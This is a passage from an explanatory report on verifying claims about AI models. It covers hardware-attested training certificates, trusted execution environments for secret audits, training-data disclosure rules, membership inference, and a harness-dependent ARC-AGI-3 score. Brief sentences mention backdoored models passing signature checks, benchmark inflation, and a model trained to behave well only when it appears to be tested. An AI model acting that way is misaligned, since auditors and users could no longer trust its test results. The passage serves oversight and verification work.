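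The blueprint could also enforce a limit on compute. Northmoor might commit to using no more than 4 × 10^25 operations, and each proof would include a running total that must stay within the limit. That would give the EU a much better figure than a developer's estimate. But like replay, it would cover only the run Northmoor had committed to, not a run on other machines.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the scheme would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training a model like Llama 3.1 405B, and that a deployable proof of concept is about 36 months away. Most of the extra cost comes from forcing the chips to add numbers in a fixed order. The figure for that part comes from the test on eight chips and leaves out the slowdown when developers split layers across chips. The blueprint would avoid this slowdown with software that nobody has written yet. The design also excludes reinforcement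 learning, training spread over several data centres, and mixture-of-experts models, so it would not cover many of today's leading systems.

The 36 months depend on coordinated progress on 13 open problems. The riskiest is a proof of backpropagation, the backward pass of a training step. According to the blueprint, nobody has demonstrated one for a model with a million parameters or more, and failure would mean redesigning the whole scheme. This seems to conflict with its own survey of earlier work, which includes a proof of one fine-tuning step on a 13-billion-parameter model. The claim may refer only to proofs of the chips' actual arithmetic, which the earlier systems replace with whole-number arithmetic. Either way, a central part of the blueprint is still untested, and 36 months looks optimistic.

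Because of this uncertainty, Cankaya makes replay in a sealed environment the main method and keeps zero-knowledge proofs as a replacement if they mature. Both methods randomly sample records that the developer committed to in advance, so a developer could start keeping such records now and choose between the methods later.

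## Certificates signed by the hardware that did the work

Replay and zero-knowledge proofs check a training run against records the developer kept. In another approach, the training hardware records what it loads as it runs and signs the record with a key the developer can't access. This doesn't require repeating any training, so rounding differences between otherwise identical runs don't matter.

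AICert is a useful example because its makers published the code and explained each step. The company Mithril Security built it with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) presents it as a proof of concept for fine-tuning.

### One run, from start-up to signature

Suppose Northmoor makes a small chatbot for a hospital by fine-tuning TinyLlama, a public model with 1.1 billion parameters, on a public file of 2,000 instructions with answers. The model and the file both appear in the worked example in Mithril Security's code repository, *AICert* (2023).

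AICert relies on a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component found in most servers. A TPM holds a secret signing key and a set of numbered registers. Software can't simply write a value into the registers used here. It can only add a measurement, usually the hash of a file, and the TPM then computes

new value = hash(old value, measurement).

The final value depends on every measurement and on their order. Because nobody can reverse a hash, a program can't restore an earlier value without restarting the machine.

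The run goes like this:

1. Northmoor starts a virtual machine on Microsoft's Azure cloud with AICert's own operating system. As the machine boots, each piece of software is hashed before it runs, and the hashes go into the registers. This is called measured boot.
2. Northmoor's computer compares these registers with their expected values. If they match, it sends the training settings.
3. AICert's server program downloads the exact versions of TinyLlama and the data file named in the settings, hashes them and adds the hashes to register 14.
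4. The training program runs without an outside connection, so it can't fetch more data.
5. The server program hashes the finished model and adds the result to register 8.
6. The TPM signs a list of the register values, called a quote, which becomes the core of the certificate.

The TPM receives hashes from the server program, not the 2,000 instructions themselves, and would sign false hashes too. The boot record makes the hashes credible, because if Northmoor had altered the server program to report the wrong data, the measurements would no longer match the expected ones. Loosening the network rules would also change a register.

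### What the buyer checks

The hospital receives the model and the certificate. AICert's software checks that the signature comes from a genuine TPM and that the machine loaded the expected software. But it has no list of correct hashes for the data or the finished model, so Mithril Security's *Attestation with Trusted Platform Modules* tells buyers to compare those hashes themselves.

The hospital can check the data by looking up the public file and comparing its hash with the one in the certificate. To check the model, it has to hash the file it received and compare that with the certificate too. Otherwise, Northmoor could deliver a different model with a genuine certificate. A hospital that only uses the chatbot over the internet can't check the model this way, because it never receives the weights.

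AICert's example identifies the model and data by SHA-1 hashes. Researchers have constructed different files that share a SHA-1 hash, so a production system should use SHA-256 throughout.

### A specimen certificate

The sample below uses the model and data from AICert's example. The hash of the finished model, the compute figure and Northmoor's statement are invented. "Proven" means the line is true if the TPM, Azure and AICert's software worked as intended.

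| Line | Entry | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | AICert's published version | Proven | Boot registers match |
| Starting model | TinyLlama 1.1B, version 036fa465… | Proven | Hash in register 14 |
| Training data | alpaca_2k_test, version d05c1cb5… | Proven | Hash in register 14 |
| Training settings | Settings file, hash 51d2c8ea… | Proven | Hashed with the other inputs |
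| Finished model | Hash 7c41e09b… | Proven | Hash in register 8 |
| Compute | 7.9 × 10^15 FLOP | Declared | Reported by the training software |
| Graphics chip | One NVIDIA A100 | Declared | None of the registers described measures it |
| Builder | Northmoor | Declared | The key identifies a machine, not a customer |
| Contents of the data | "No private customer messages" | Declared | A hash identifies a file without describing it |
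| Right to use the data | – | Absent | No measurement could show it |
| Data used to train TinyLlama | – | Absent | The run began with a finished model |
| Test scores | – | Absent | AICert lists this as a future feature |
| Northmoor's other runs | – | Absent | The certificate covers one run |

The compute figure assumes three passes over 400,000 tokens, so the shortcut formula gives 6 × (1.1 × 10^9) × (1.2 × 10^6) operations. Mithril Security considers the training software's figure more accurate than the chip's peak speed multiplied by the running time. That is probably right, but the TPM certifies only which program reported the figure and did not count any operations itself.

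The certificate proves that a particular file went into the training, but not that anyone obtained it lawfully, which the next section covers. Mithril Security's *AICert tech overview* says the tool "can only certify that a specific piece of code was executed on some data", and that users must check the code and data separately. The company's *AICert* product page makes a broader claim, that customers can "prove absence of copyrighted data for training".

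A person could check all 2,000 instructions for copyrighted text. But TinyLlama was trained on about 3 trillion tokens before the certified run began, and any book among them may still influence the hospital's chatbot. To prove that the model was never trained on a particular text, Northmoor would need certificates for every earlier stage of training, and somebody would have to search all the data they covered.

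The certificate leaves Northmoor's data claim at tier 2, because no outsider has examined the data. The certificate is still much stronger evidence than a list of sources, since Northmoor can't easily name one file and train on another. If an independent auditor opens the file, confirms its hash and checks its contents, the claim reaches tier 3.

AICert is also far from ready for a model like Alder, whose training took more than four billion times as many operations as the specimen run. Aguirre and Millet say it works only for fine-tuning, on Azure, with data publicly available online. As of 2024, no third party had audited it. The repository carries a warning against production use, and a copy from May 2025 shows no code changes after June 2024.

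### The same statement without special hardware

Northmoor could issue a similar certificate without a TPM. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes that developers record the data, code, software environment, training settings and type of chip in a standard format called in-toto. The developer signs these records with Sigstore, a software-signing system, and ties them to the hash of the released model. Before a buyer's systems accept the model, a program checks the signatures and scans the files for malicious code. It then admits the model, blocks it, or sets it aside for a person to examine.

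Because the statements contain the model's hash, nobody can pass them off as a description of another model. But a valid signature shows who signed a statement, not whether it is true. If Northmoor trained on file B and signs a statement that it used file A, the signature check will pass, because it doesn't involve the training run. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (2025) describes a similar problem with the fact sheets that accompany models on public download sites, where nothing prevents a publisher from lying. Signing a fact sheet would at least make it harder for the publisher to deny having written it, as a type 2.1 document does for a steel mill.

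The TPM's signature has the same limitation, since it proves only that the registers held certain values. But Northmoor can't use the TPM's key to sign whatever it likes, as it can with its own key. To produce a valid quote with false hashes, it would have to defeat the TPM or find a flaw in the measured software.

Tan and colleagues focus mainly on tampering by outsiders, such as a criminal who replaces a popular model with a malicious copy, and signatures are well suited to that problem. Their position paper includes a plan for experiments but no results. They warn that a model with valid signatures may still contain a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that a rare input triggers.

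### Shutting out the operator of the machine

A TPM records which software started, but it doesn't stop the machine's operator from reading or changing what is in memory. AICert's documentation therefore lists the cloud provider among the parties a buyer must trust. AICert also uses a virtual TPM supplied by the cloud provider, Microsoft, so its certificates depend heavily on that company.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) reduces this dependence. It is a protected area whose memory the processor encrypts and blocks other software from accessing, including the host machine's operating system. Intel's version, TDX, can protect an entire virtual machine. NVIDIA's confidential computing mode extends the protection to graphics chips and encrypts the connection between them and the processor.

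Before sending anything secret to such a machine, a checker asks for proof that it is genuine. For a graphics chip, the check has five parts:

1. **Device key.** The chip contains a secret key, fixed in the hardware during manufacture, that gives it a unique identity.
2. **Measurement.** The chip hashes its own firmware and settings as it starts.
3. **Fresh challenge.** The checker sends a new random number, so that nobody can answer with an old report.
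4. **Signed report.** The chip returns the measurements and the random number, signed with a key that its device key vouches for.
5. **Chain of certificates.** One certificate vouches for the chip's key, another for the key that signed the first, and so on up to NVIDIA's own key.

The checker also needs to know which measurements are acceptable and whether the manufacturer has withdrawn any of the certificates. NVIDIA runs online services for both. The processor produces a similar report, with a certificate chain that ends at Intel.

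The two reports cover the machine and its software but not the training, which *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) adds. Its program runs inside the protected virtual machine, hashes an operation's inputs and outputs, and places the hashes in the signed report. It can certify training, fine-tuning and tests. For a test, it links the hashes of a model, a set of questions and a score, which would fill one of the blanks in the specimen.

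Large datasets don't fit in protected memory, so the program has to read them from an ordinary disk that the operator could tamper with. It therefore hashes each record at the moment of use. Training usually reads records in random order, which would change a normal running hash, so Chantasantitam and colleagues turn each record into a large number and multiply the numbers together:

H = h(record 1) × h(record 2) × … × h(record n), modulo a large prime.

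If three records had the values 3, 5 and 7 and the prime were 11, the product would be 105 and the remainder 6, whatever order the records were multiplied in. Each record is hashed together with its position in the dataset, so the result changes if the operator supplies the wrong record for a position.

On a machine with one NVIDIA H100 chip, this added 24 minutes to a 401-minute training run of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Fine-tuning models with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters took at most about 2% longer. These figures exclude the slowdown from the protection itself. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured that slowdown on a newer machine with eight chips. Turning the protection on reduced speed by 1% to 3% when a well-configured machine was answering users, and by 10% to 13% during training, when the chips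 exchange far more encrypted data. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, and assumed the hardware was secure.

Both experiments were far smaller than a cluster of 10,000 chips. Chantasantitam and colleagues leave training across several machines to future work, and Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between machines. Many older chips have no such protection. For these, *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes a compromise in which a protected processor holds the model, sends the heavy arithmetic to ordinary graphics chips, and then recalculates random parts of their work.

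Another weakness is that the report describes the software as it was at the start. An attacker who later exploits a flaw in that software could replace the model's weights after the program has hashed them, and the report would still look correct. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (2026), by Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, addresses this with a monitor that checks where a program writes in memory while it runs. The monitor made requests to simple decision trees take 7% longer on average, but more than doubled the time for small neural networks. They did not test it on language models.

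### A test in which both sides keep their secrets

TEEs could also settle a common dispute over testing. Northmoor doesn't want to give Alder's weights to an auditor, and the auditor doesn't want to show Northmoor the test questions in case it trains Alder on them. In *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), both parties send the weights and the questions to a protected machine that neither can look into.

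The protected machine starts from a public program and generates a pair of keys, one secret and one public. It publishes the public key with a signed report of the software it is running. After both parties check the report, Northmoor uses the public key to encrypt the model, and the auditor uses it to encrypt the exam. Only the machine can decrypt them. It runs the exam in a sealed-off compartment, so that code from either side can't interfere with the record, and releases one overall result. The hardware signs the hashes of the model, the exam and the result, which go into a public log.

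The machine that later serves users can then check that it has loaded the model in the log and sign each answer. The hospital that uses a chatbot over the internet can't hash the weights itself, but it could use these signatures to verify that its answers came from the model the auditor tested.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud with Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. They ran 500 prompts from each of three tests, covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic replies. The protected machine had no graphics chip and little memory, so they compressed the model by storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16.

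| | Protected machine, compressed model | Graphics chip, full model |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers on the knowledge test | 51.4% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.6% |

By the paper's own prices, the protected prototype costs about 48 times as much as running the model on a graphics chip. The paper's headline figure for the prototype is 21.7 times, but that ratio applies to an ordinary processor without protection ($2.61 per 100,000 tokens). The prototype is also about 110 times slower than the graphics chip. If Alder's chemistry exam needed 500 answers of 500 tokens each, the prototype would take 38 hours to finish it, even with a model far smaller than Alder.

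These costs come mainly from the lack of a graphics chip. Schnabl and colleagues expected a version with protected graphics chips to cost as little as five times the unprotected price. Later measurements by Asad and Grunseid suggest that the overhead could be much smaller. Asad and Grunseid also ran protected models across eight chips, which Schnabl and colleagues had listed as impossible.

The compression is a more serious problem for customers who use the full model, because the certified score belongs to the compressed one. The protocol can prove that Northmoor derived the compressed version from the full model, and Schnabl and colleagues treat its score as a valid approximation of the full model's. But the two versions' scores differed by 7.5 percentage points on the knowledge test, partly because they also ran with different context sizes.

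If an independent auditor supplies the test and the hardware certifies which model took it, a claim about the score can reach tier 4 without the auditor visiting Northmoor. She still can't tell whether Northmoor trained the model to behave well only when it appears to be under test. Users never see the questions, so they also have to trust her choice of test.

### Whom the checker still has to trust

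Every scheme that uses protected hardware requires trusting the manufacturer. If NVIDIA's signing keys leaked, or NVIDIA made a mistake in its list of acceptable measurements, false reports could pass. Consulting a second company may not help. For example, Intel's service for checking the processor and graphics chip together forwards the graphics chip's report to NVIDIA and passes on the answer. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on hardware from several manufacturers. A false result would then require more than one failure, but a weakness in any one of the machines could expose the model and the questions.

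The checker also relies on the measured software. A hash shows which program the machine ran, but someone has to read the program to know whether it records the right things. AICert's code is public, so anyone can read it.

Who controls the machine matters most for a developer's certificate, because researchers with physical access have broken the protection of such hardware. The PAL\*M design excludes physical attacks from its guarantees. Schnabl and colleagues count on encrypted memory to prevent these attacks, which now looks too optimistic. Scher and Thiergart warn that even the best available chips may not withstand a determined government.

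When Northmoor rents machines from a cloud company, Northmoor's staff normally can't touch them, so forging a certificate would require help from inside the cloud company. The certificate is therefore valuable if the cloud company has no stake in Northmoor's success. When Northmoor owns the machines, as Meta did for Llama 3.1, it has both the strongest motive to cheat and unlimited, unsupervised physical access to the hardware. A certificate from such a machine can still reveal honest mistakes, such as training on the wrong version of a file, and it makes casual fraud harder. But a buyer who suspects Northmoor of deception should give the certificate little more weight than Northmoor's own signature.

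She may not be able to tell from the signed report which situation she is in. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out that NVIDIA's reports identify the chip but not its location. She would need separate evidence of where the machine stood and who could open it, for example from an inspector who visited the site and sealed the equipment before the run.

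## Training data: a public summary and a private certificate

A hash can identify Alder's training data but doesn't show what is in it, so a buyer who wants to know needs a written description. The EU AI Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to publish one, called the public summary of training content. Fairly Trained, a non-profit organisation, offers a private alternative, a certificate for models whose developers had permission to use all their training data.

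### What the EU form covers

The duty to publish a summary applies regardless of a model's training compute, and it includes open-source models. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form. The summary covers every stage of training, but not documents that a model only looks up while answering a user.

| Part of the form | What Northmoor must give | What it may leave out |
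|---|---|---|
| Size and type | For text, one of three ranges: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more; kinds of content; languages | The exact size and the share from each source |
| Public datasets | Names and links for any that make up more than 3% of the public data of that kind | Names of smaller ones |
| Licensed data | Whether it has licences from rights holders, and for text, images, audio or video | Who the rights holders are |
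| Other private datasets | Names of the main ones that are publicly known, and a general description of the rest | Names of those not publicly known |
| Scraped websites | Names and behaviour of its crawlers (programs that collect web pages), dates, kinds of site, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content | The other domains and all individual pages |
| User data | Whether it used conversations with its models or data from its other services | How much it used |
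| Synthetic data | Which models generated it | How much it used |
| Processing | How it respected copyright holders' opt-outs and removed illegal content | Trade secrets |

Alder, with about 14 trillion tokens, would fall into the top size range. The middle range is so wide that one model in it could have 10,000 times as much training text as another.

The domain list is more informative. If Northmoor scraped 2 million domains, it would have to list the 200,000 that supplied the most content. A newspaper's site would probably be on the list, but a small blog probably would not. The European Commission recommends, but does not require, that developers tell the owners of unlisted sites on request whether their content was used. A small or medium-sized company needs to list only 5% of its domains or 1,000, whichever is lower, so if it scraped 2 million domains, it would have to list only 1,000.

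The questions about user data are the most relevant to Northmoor's claim that Alder's training data contained no private messages from customers, but answering "no" to both would not fully cover that claim. The questions exclude customer data used to fine-tune a model for a specific purpose, and a customer's message could also be in a dataset that Northmoor bought from another company.

The AI Office may check whether a developer has filled in the form correctly, demand corrections and impose the same maximum fine as for a false compute figure. But it will not check whether the developer used a particular work, and it leaves such disputes to mediation and the courts. The summary is therefore a self-declaration. It is at tier 2 where it gives sources that a reader can look up, and at tier 1 where it gives only a "yes" or "no".

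### Bria's summary and its grade

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz had found only four published summaries by January 2026, along with a similar document from Microsoft. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026), they scored all five against a checklist of up to 242 points, such as whether the provider's name was present and whether an answer was clear. They then gave each document one grade for transparency and another for usefulness.

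The summary for Bria 3.2, from the Israeli company Bria, shows that a developer can get full marks for transparency about its data without naming anyone whose work it used. Bria reported training the model only on licensed data, so the form required it to say only that it had licences and what kinds of data they covered. Blankvoort and colleagues gave the summary full marks for transparency on all six parts about data sources and processing. It lost marks elsewhere for lacking contact details for the company itself, a version number and links to further documentation. Overall, it earned a B+ for transparency and an A for usefulness.

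The paper describes the overall transparency score as the average of the section scores. Bria's eight sections average about 93%, but its overall score is 87%, which is a reason for some caution about the exact scores.

Microsoft's document for its Phi-4 model received much lower grades, a D and an F. On public data, Microsoft wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". It left out the form's part about user data. However, Microsoft had not labelled the document as an EU summary, so Blankvoort and colleagues may have graded it against a form it was not meant to follow. The best grades, an A and an A+, went to Apertus, a family of open models from the Swiss AI Initiative.

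These grades measure how well developers completed the form. The assessors read the documents but did not inspect any training data, so a carefully written false summary could have earned an A.

### What the largest developers disclose

The same search found no summary from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. Blankvoort and colleagues, in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (March 2026), argued that well-funded companies could certainly do what small open-source teams had already done. They suspected that the companies were taking advantage of the year in which the duty applied but the Commission could not enforce it. After that year ended in August 2026, the AI Office sent requests about missing summaries to companies that had also stayed out of its informal talks about compliance, according to Mondaq. For models released before August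 2025, developers may leave gaps in the summary if they explain why the information is missing or too burdensome to retrieve.

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) measures disclosure more strictly in its transparency index of December 2025. The index's *OpenAI Transparency Report* covers the models o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI received one of the 20 training-data points, for naming its web crawler and explaining how site owners can block it. It received no point for outside access because it named no financially independent organisation that could examine the data.

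Even a complete EU summary might not earn many more points from Stanford CRFM. For example, Stanford CRFM wants the amount of data to one significant figure and the names of the five largest licensed sources, but the EU form requires only a broad range for the amount and a "yes" for licensed data.

California also has a disclosure law, the Training Data Transparency Act (AB 2013), which took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers to disclose their data sources, when they collected the data, and whether it includes copyrighted or personal information, according to PYMNTS's *Courts Split on Whether AI Training Is Fair Use*. These disclosures are also self-declarations.

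### The Fairly Trained certificate

Ed Newton-Rex founded Fairly Trained after leaving Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, over its use of copyrighted work without permission. Under Fairly Trained's *Licensed Model Certification*, every item of training data must meet one of four conditions:

- someone with the necessary rights supplied it for training under a contract;
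- it has an open licence that allows the use;
- it is in the public domain worldwide;
- the developer owns it.

The same conditions apply to any outside model the developer builds on and any model that generates its synthetic data. All the data behind TinyLlama would therefore have to meet them for the hospital's chatbot to qualify.

An applicant for Fairly Trained's certificate fills in a short online form, then answers a longer list of questions in writing. Newton-Rex said in an early 2024 Scientific American interview, *This Computer Scientist Seeks a Future Where AI Development Values Copyright*, that the questions mainly concern what the training data is and how the company ensures that its employees use nothing else. The applicant must also have robust processes for checking suppliers' rights and recording the data used in each training run. Fairly Trained reviews the answers and may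 ask for more information.

Fairly Trained grants the certificate once it is confident that it understands the data and processes and that the licences are in place, but it doesn't inspect the company's systems. "A lot of this is trust-based right now," Newton-Rex told Scientific American. He thought this was adequate because companies that train without permission are fairly open about it. That was reasonable when the certificate was new and had little commercial value. If customers start to insist on the certificate, companies without permission will have a reason to hide it.

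The low fees also suggest a light examination. A company with more than $10 million in revenue pays $500 to submit its answers and, if it succeeds, $6,000 a year. The cheapest audit estimated by Brundage and colleagues costs about 46 times those two fees combined. Fairly Trained also earns 13 times as much in the first year from a large company it approves as from one it rejects, and Newton-Rex told VentureBeat at the launch that the organisation had no other funding. However, its supporters included Universal Music Group and other rights holders, who would presumably object if it became lenient.

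A company can obtain the certificate for itself, for one product or for a single model. Bria was among the first nine companies certified, but a buyer of Bria 3.2 would still need to check whether Bria's certificate covers that model. Fairly Trained re-evaluates each certificate every year. According to its *FAQs*, certified companies are expected to report any change in their practices that would disqualify them, and Fairly Trained then rescinds the certificate. It may also withdraw a certificate, without a refund, if new information would have changed its decision.

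The certificate mostly leaves a data claim at tier 2, because an outsider has questioned the developer but relied on answers written for the review rather than examining the underlying records. Thompson criticised paperwork reviews in the steel industry for much the same weakness. If the reviewer reads the licence contracts, the claim that the developer holds those licences could reach tier 3.

The certificate differs from the law in its standard as well as its level of proof. Some developers argue that they need no licence because of fair use, a US doctrine that permits some copying without permission. Fairly Trained invites applications only from developers that don't rely on this argument, so a model could be lawful and still not qualify. A licence from a record label or picture library counts as consent even if no individual artist agreed. In early 2024 Newton-Rex knew of no large language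 model that could qualify, but in March of that year Music Business Worldwide reported that Fairly Trained had certified one.

### Four claims about the same data

"Where did the data come from?" sounds like one question, but a developer's answer usually combines several claims that need different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence an auditor could use | How the claim could still mislead |
|---|---|---|
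| The data came from these sources | Crawler logs, download records, invoices | The supplier may have copied it from someone else |
| Northmoor had the right to use it | Licence contracts and checks on who owned the rights | The licence may not cover AI training |
| Northmoor filtered out forbidden material | The filter's code and a test of how much it misses | A filter can work well and still miss thousands of items |
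| Northmoor used nothing else | A complete training record and a search of all the data in it | Other data may have entered through an earlier model |

A lawsuit against ROSS Intelligence, which built a legal-research tool, shows why source and rights need separate checks. According to Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026), ROSS obtained thousands of question-and-answer memos from a third party. The memos were built from headnotes (short summaries of points in court opinions) that belonged to the publisher Thomson Reuters. ROSS could have accurately named its supplier without revealing Thomson Reuters' rights. A US appeals court agreed with the trial judge that ROSS's use of the material was not fair use.

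Identical files can differ in legal status. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), Legal 500 reports, a US trial judge accepted fair use as a defence for training on lawfully obtained books but rejected it for the company's library of pirated ones. If Northmoor bought an e-book and also downloaded an identical copy from a pirate site, both files would have the same hash. An auditor would need the purchase records to tell which one Northmoor had used.

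An auditor also needs to test the filter itself, for example by putting 200 invented customer messages into a copy of Northmoor's raw data and running the filter. If it removes 196, it catches about 98% of messages like these. If the raw data contained 50,000 real messages, about 1,000 would probably remain. Northmoor could then truthfully say that it had filtered out private messages, but its claim that the training data contained none would be false.

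### Proving that nothing else was used

The last claim in the table, that Northmoor used nothing beyond its declared sources, is the hardest to prove because it is a negative. An auditor has to account for everything Northmoor trained on, whereas one contract can establish that it licensed a particular archive.

Suppose that one document in 100,000 comes from a publisher that refused permission. By the sampling formula from the first section, the number of documents the auditor must draw for a 95% chance of finding at least one is

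n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.00001) ≈ 300,000.

At one minute per document, reading them would take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work. She would also have to recognise the publisher's articles, which may no longer carry its name.

If the publisher gives her a list of its articles, she can search all the data instead. She first has Northmoor commit to the dataset, so it can't remove anything after seeing the list. Then a program hashes every document and looks for the hashes of the publisher's articles. At about four bytes per token, Alder's 14 trillion tokens take up 56 terabytes. A machine that reads and hashes one gigabyte a second would finish in about 16 hours.

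This search finds only exact copies, so changing one comma is enough to hide an article. A better program would look for long runs of words, such as 50 in a row, that appear in both collections. That would catch articles with new headlines or missing paragraphs, though not translations or thorough paraphrases. The publisher might not want to give Northmoor its archive, and Northmoor might not want to show its data to the auditor. A protected machine, like the one Schnabl and colleagues used for secret exams, could in principle run the search for them.

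Northmoor's claim about customer messages is unusually well suited to a full search, because the company already holds the messages. The auditor can compare the message archive with the training data once she has checked that the archive is complete. Other negative claims are much harder to check this way. Nobody has a list of all private information or all pirated books, so a search that finds nothing can rule out only the items the auditor searched for.

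The search also covers only the data that Northmoor committed to. The auditor needs a training record checked by replay, or a certificate from trustworthy hardware, to know that Alder was trained on that dataset. Even then, an earlier model may have learned from forbidden articles and written some of Alder's synthetic data, passing on what it learned without copying a sentence. The European Commission anticipated this, and the form requires general information about the training data of unreleased models that generated synthetic data. The developer must give this information only if it knows it and only so far as it is needed to prevent circumvention, and the information is also self-declared.

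### What outsiders can infer from the model

An author who suspects Northmoor of using her novel can't search its dataset without permission, but she can query Alder. Models often respond differently to text they were trained on, for example by predicting the next word with more confidence. In membership inference, people use such differences to try to determine whether a particular item was in a model's training data.

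In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) trained a second model to recognise differences between the first model's predictions on its training data and on other data. They needed only to send the first model inputs and read its outputs. They tested the method on models built with commercial services from Google and Amazon, using data that included hospital discharge records, and showed that such models can leak private information by revealing who was in the training data. An author who wants to prove that her work was in the training data needs stronger evidence, because she has to convince someone else that the result isn't a coincidence.

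Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that such tests can't provide that evidence. Their argument has three steps:

1. The author must show that her test has a low false positive rate, meaning that it would rarely accuse a model that had not been trained on her novel.
2. To measure that rate, she needs to know how Alder would have behaved if Northmoor had trained it on everything except her novel.
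3. She can't find out, because she doesn't know what else was in the data and can't afford to train another Alder.

She might try to avoid the problem by comparing her novel with books published after Alder's training ended. If Alder predicts her text better, it may have been trained on the novel. But it may also predict older books better in general, because newer ones mention people and events that weren't in its training data. She can't separate the two explanations without a second Alder.

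Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that membership inference tests often wrongly flag items that closely resemble something in the training data. They imagine an auditor who presents a test result to a judge, and a company that discredits her by showing how often the test makes this mistake. They conclude that the tests can identify a group of similar items that a model has memorised, but can't reliably tell which of them it was trained on. An author whose plot summary appears on hundreds of fan sites could easily face this objection.

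*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) considers the dispute from the position of a model's owner who wants to rebut an accusation. Northmoor could best answer the novelist with a training record that an auditor had checked and searched for her novel. Membership inference can't replace that record, because even if the result is negative, Alder may have learned too little from a single training pass over the novel for the test to detect it.

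Zhang and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can support a sound proof. The first uses canaries, pieces of text planted in a work so that their owner can look for them later. For example, the author might generate 1,000 random sentences, pick one at random and publish it on her website with the novel. After Alder's release, she measures how well it predicts each of the 1,000. If Alder never saw the published sentence, that sentence has a one in 1,000 chance of ranking first. She knows this because she made the random choice herself, so she doesn't need a second Alder. The second kind of evidence, watermarked training data, also relies on a mark that the owner added before training.

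Neither method helps with a book that was published without such marks, but the third, data extraction, sometimes does. If Alder reproduces several pages of the novel word for word, coincidence is not a plausible explanation. The author would still have to consider whether the pages came from a lawful quotation or a licensed copy. If Alder reproduces nothing, Northmoor may still have used the book.

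### Inspection through the courts

A lawsuit can give outsiders access that neither the EU form nor the Fairly Trained certificate provides, because a judge can order a developer to let experts examine its training data. If the court appoints an expert with no stake in the case, her review of the records could raise a data claim to tier 3, and a search with her own tools could raise it to tier 4. An expert hired by the author might search more thoroughly but would not count as independent.

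Courts are already making findings about training data. The Munich Regional Court ruled in November 2025 that ChatGPT had used lyrics from the repertoire of GEMA, a German music-licensing society, without a licence, as reported in Music Business Worldwide's *As GEMA awaits its Suno copyright verdict*. But litigation covers only the works in dispute, often years after training. The parties may also settle, as they did in *Bartz*, in which case the experts' findings may never become public.

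## A test score: GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

Test scores should be easier to verify than training data, because an outsider who can send questions to a model can test it again. But a score can depend on the harness, which is the software that supplies the model's prompts, tools and memory and sets its limits during a test. On 3 September 2026, one independent tester published ARC-AGI-3 scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra of 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

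### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small puzzle games from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, which describes them in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The model sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. On each turn it can press one of a few keys, undo its last move or select a cell. Nobody tells it the rules or the goal, so it has to work them out by playing.

The score depends on how many moves the model needs as well as on whether it finishes. Ten members of the public tried each game, and for each level ARC Prize takes the median number of moves among those who finished. If h is this baseline and a is the model's number of moves, then

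level score = (h / a)².

If the baseline is 10 moves, a model that takes 20 gets 25% for the level, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Later levels carry more weight, and the final score is the average over all games.

A score of 100% is therefore a demanding standard. ARC Prize says that humans can solve every game, by which it means that at least two of the ten testers finished each one. OpenAI estimated in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. The lower of Astra's two scores, 62.7%, may be better than an average person's, although it comes from different games.

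ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, which anyone can play, and two hidden sets of 55 games each. ARC Prize uses the semi-private set to test commercial models over the internet, so the developers' computers receive the questions. It keeps the fully private set for its prize competition.

Scores on public questions are easy to inflate. To demonstrate this, ARC Prize released a program that replays a human's moves and gets 100% on the public games. The original ARC-AGI puzzles had a similar problem. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* reports that an earlier competition's winning program scored 39% on public puzzles but only 17% on semi-private ones. Another system did equally well on both, so a good public score isn't always inflated.

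### How ARC Prize verifies a score

ARC Prize recognises a score as verified only if it comes from a hidden test set and its own verification process. Under ARC Prize's testing policy, a test of a commercial model goes like this:

1. ARC Prize chooses the model and writes a public configuration file with the model's name, reasoning levels and token limits.
2. The developer agrees not to retain any test data.
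3. ARC Prize runs the semi-private games once at each chosen setting, using open-source testing code. By default, it gives the model no web search or other tools.
4. It publishes the score, the cost and the harness, along with replays of the model's play.

A verified score is at tier 4 because an outsider, ARC Prize, runs the test. ARC Prize accepts donations from AI companies, but it discloses them and gives donors no access to the hidden games and no say over results. Three academics review its methods but not each score.

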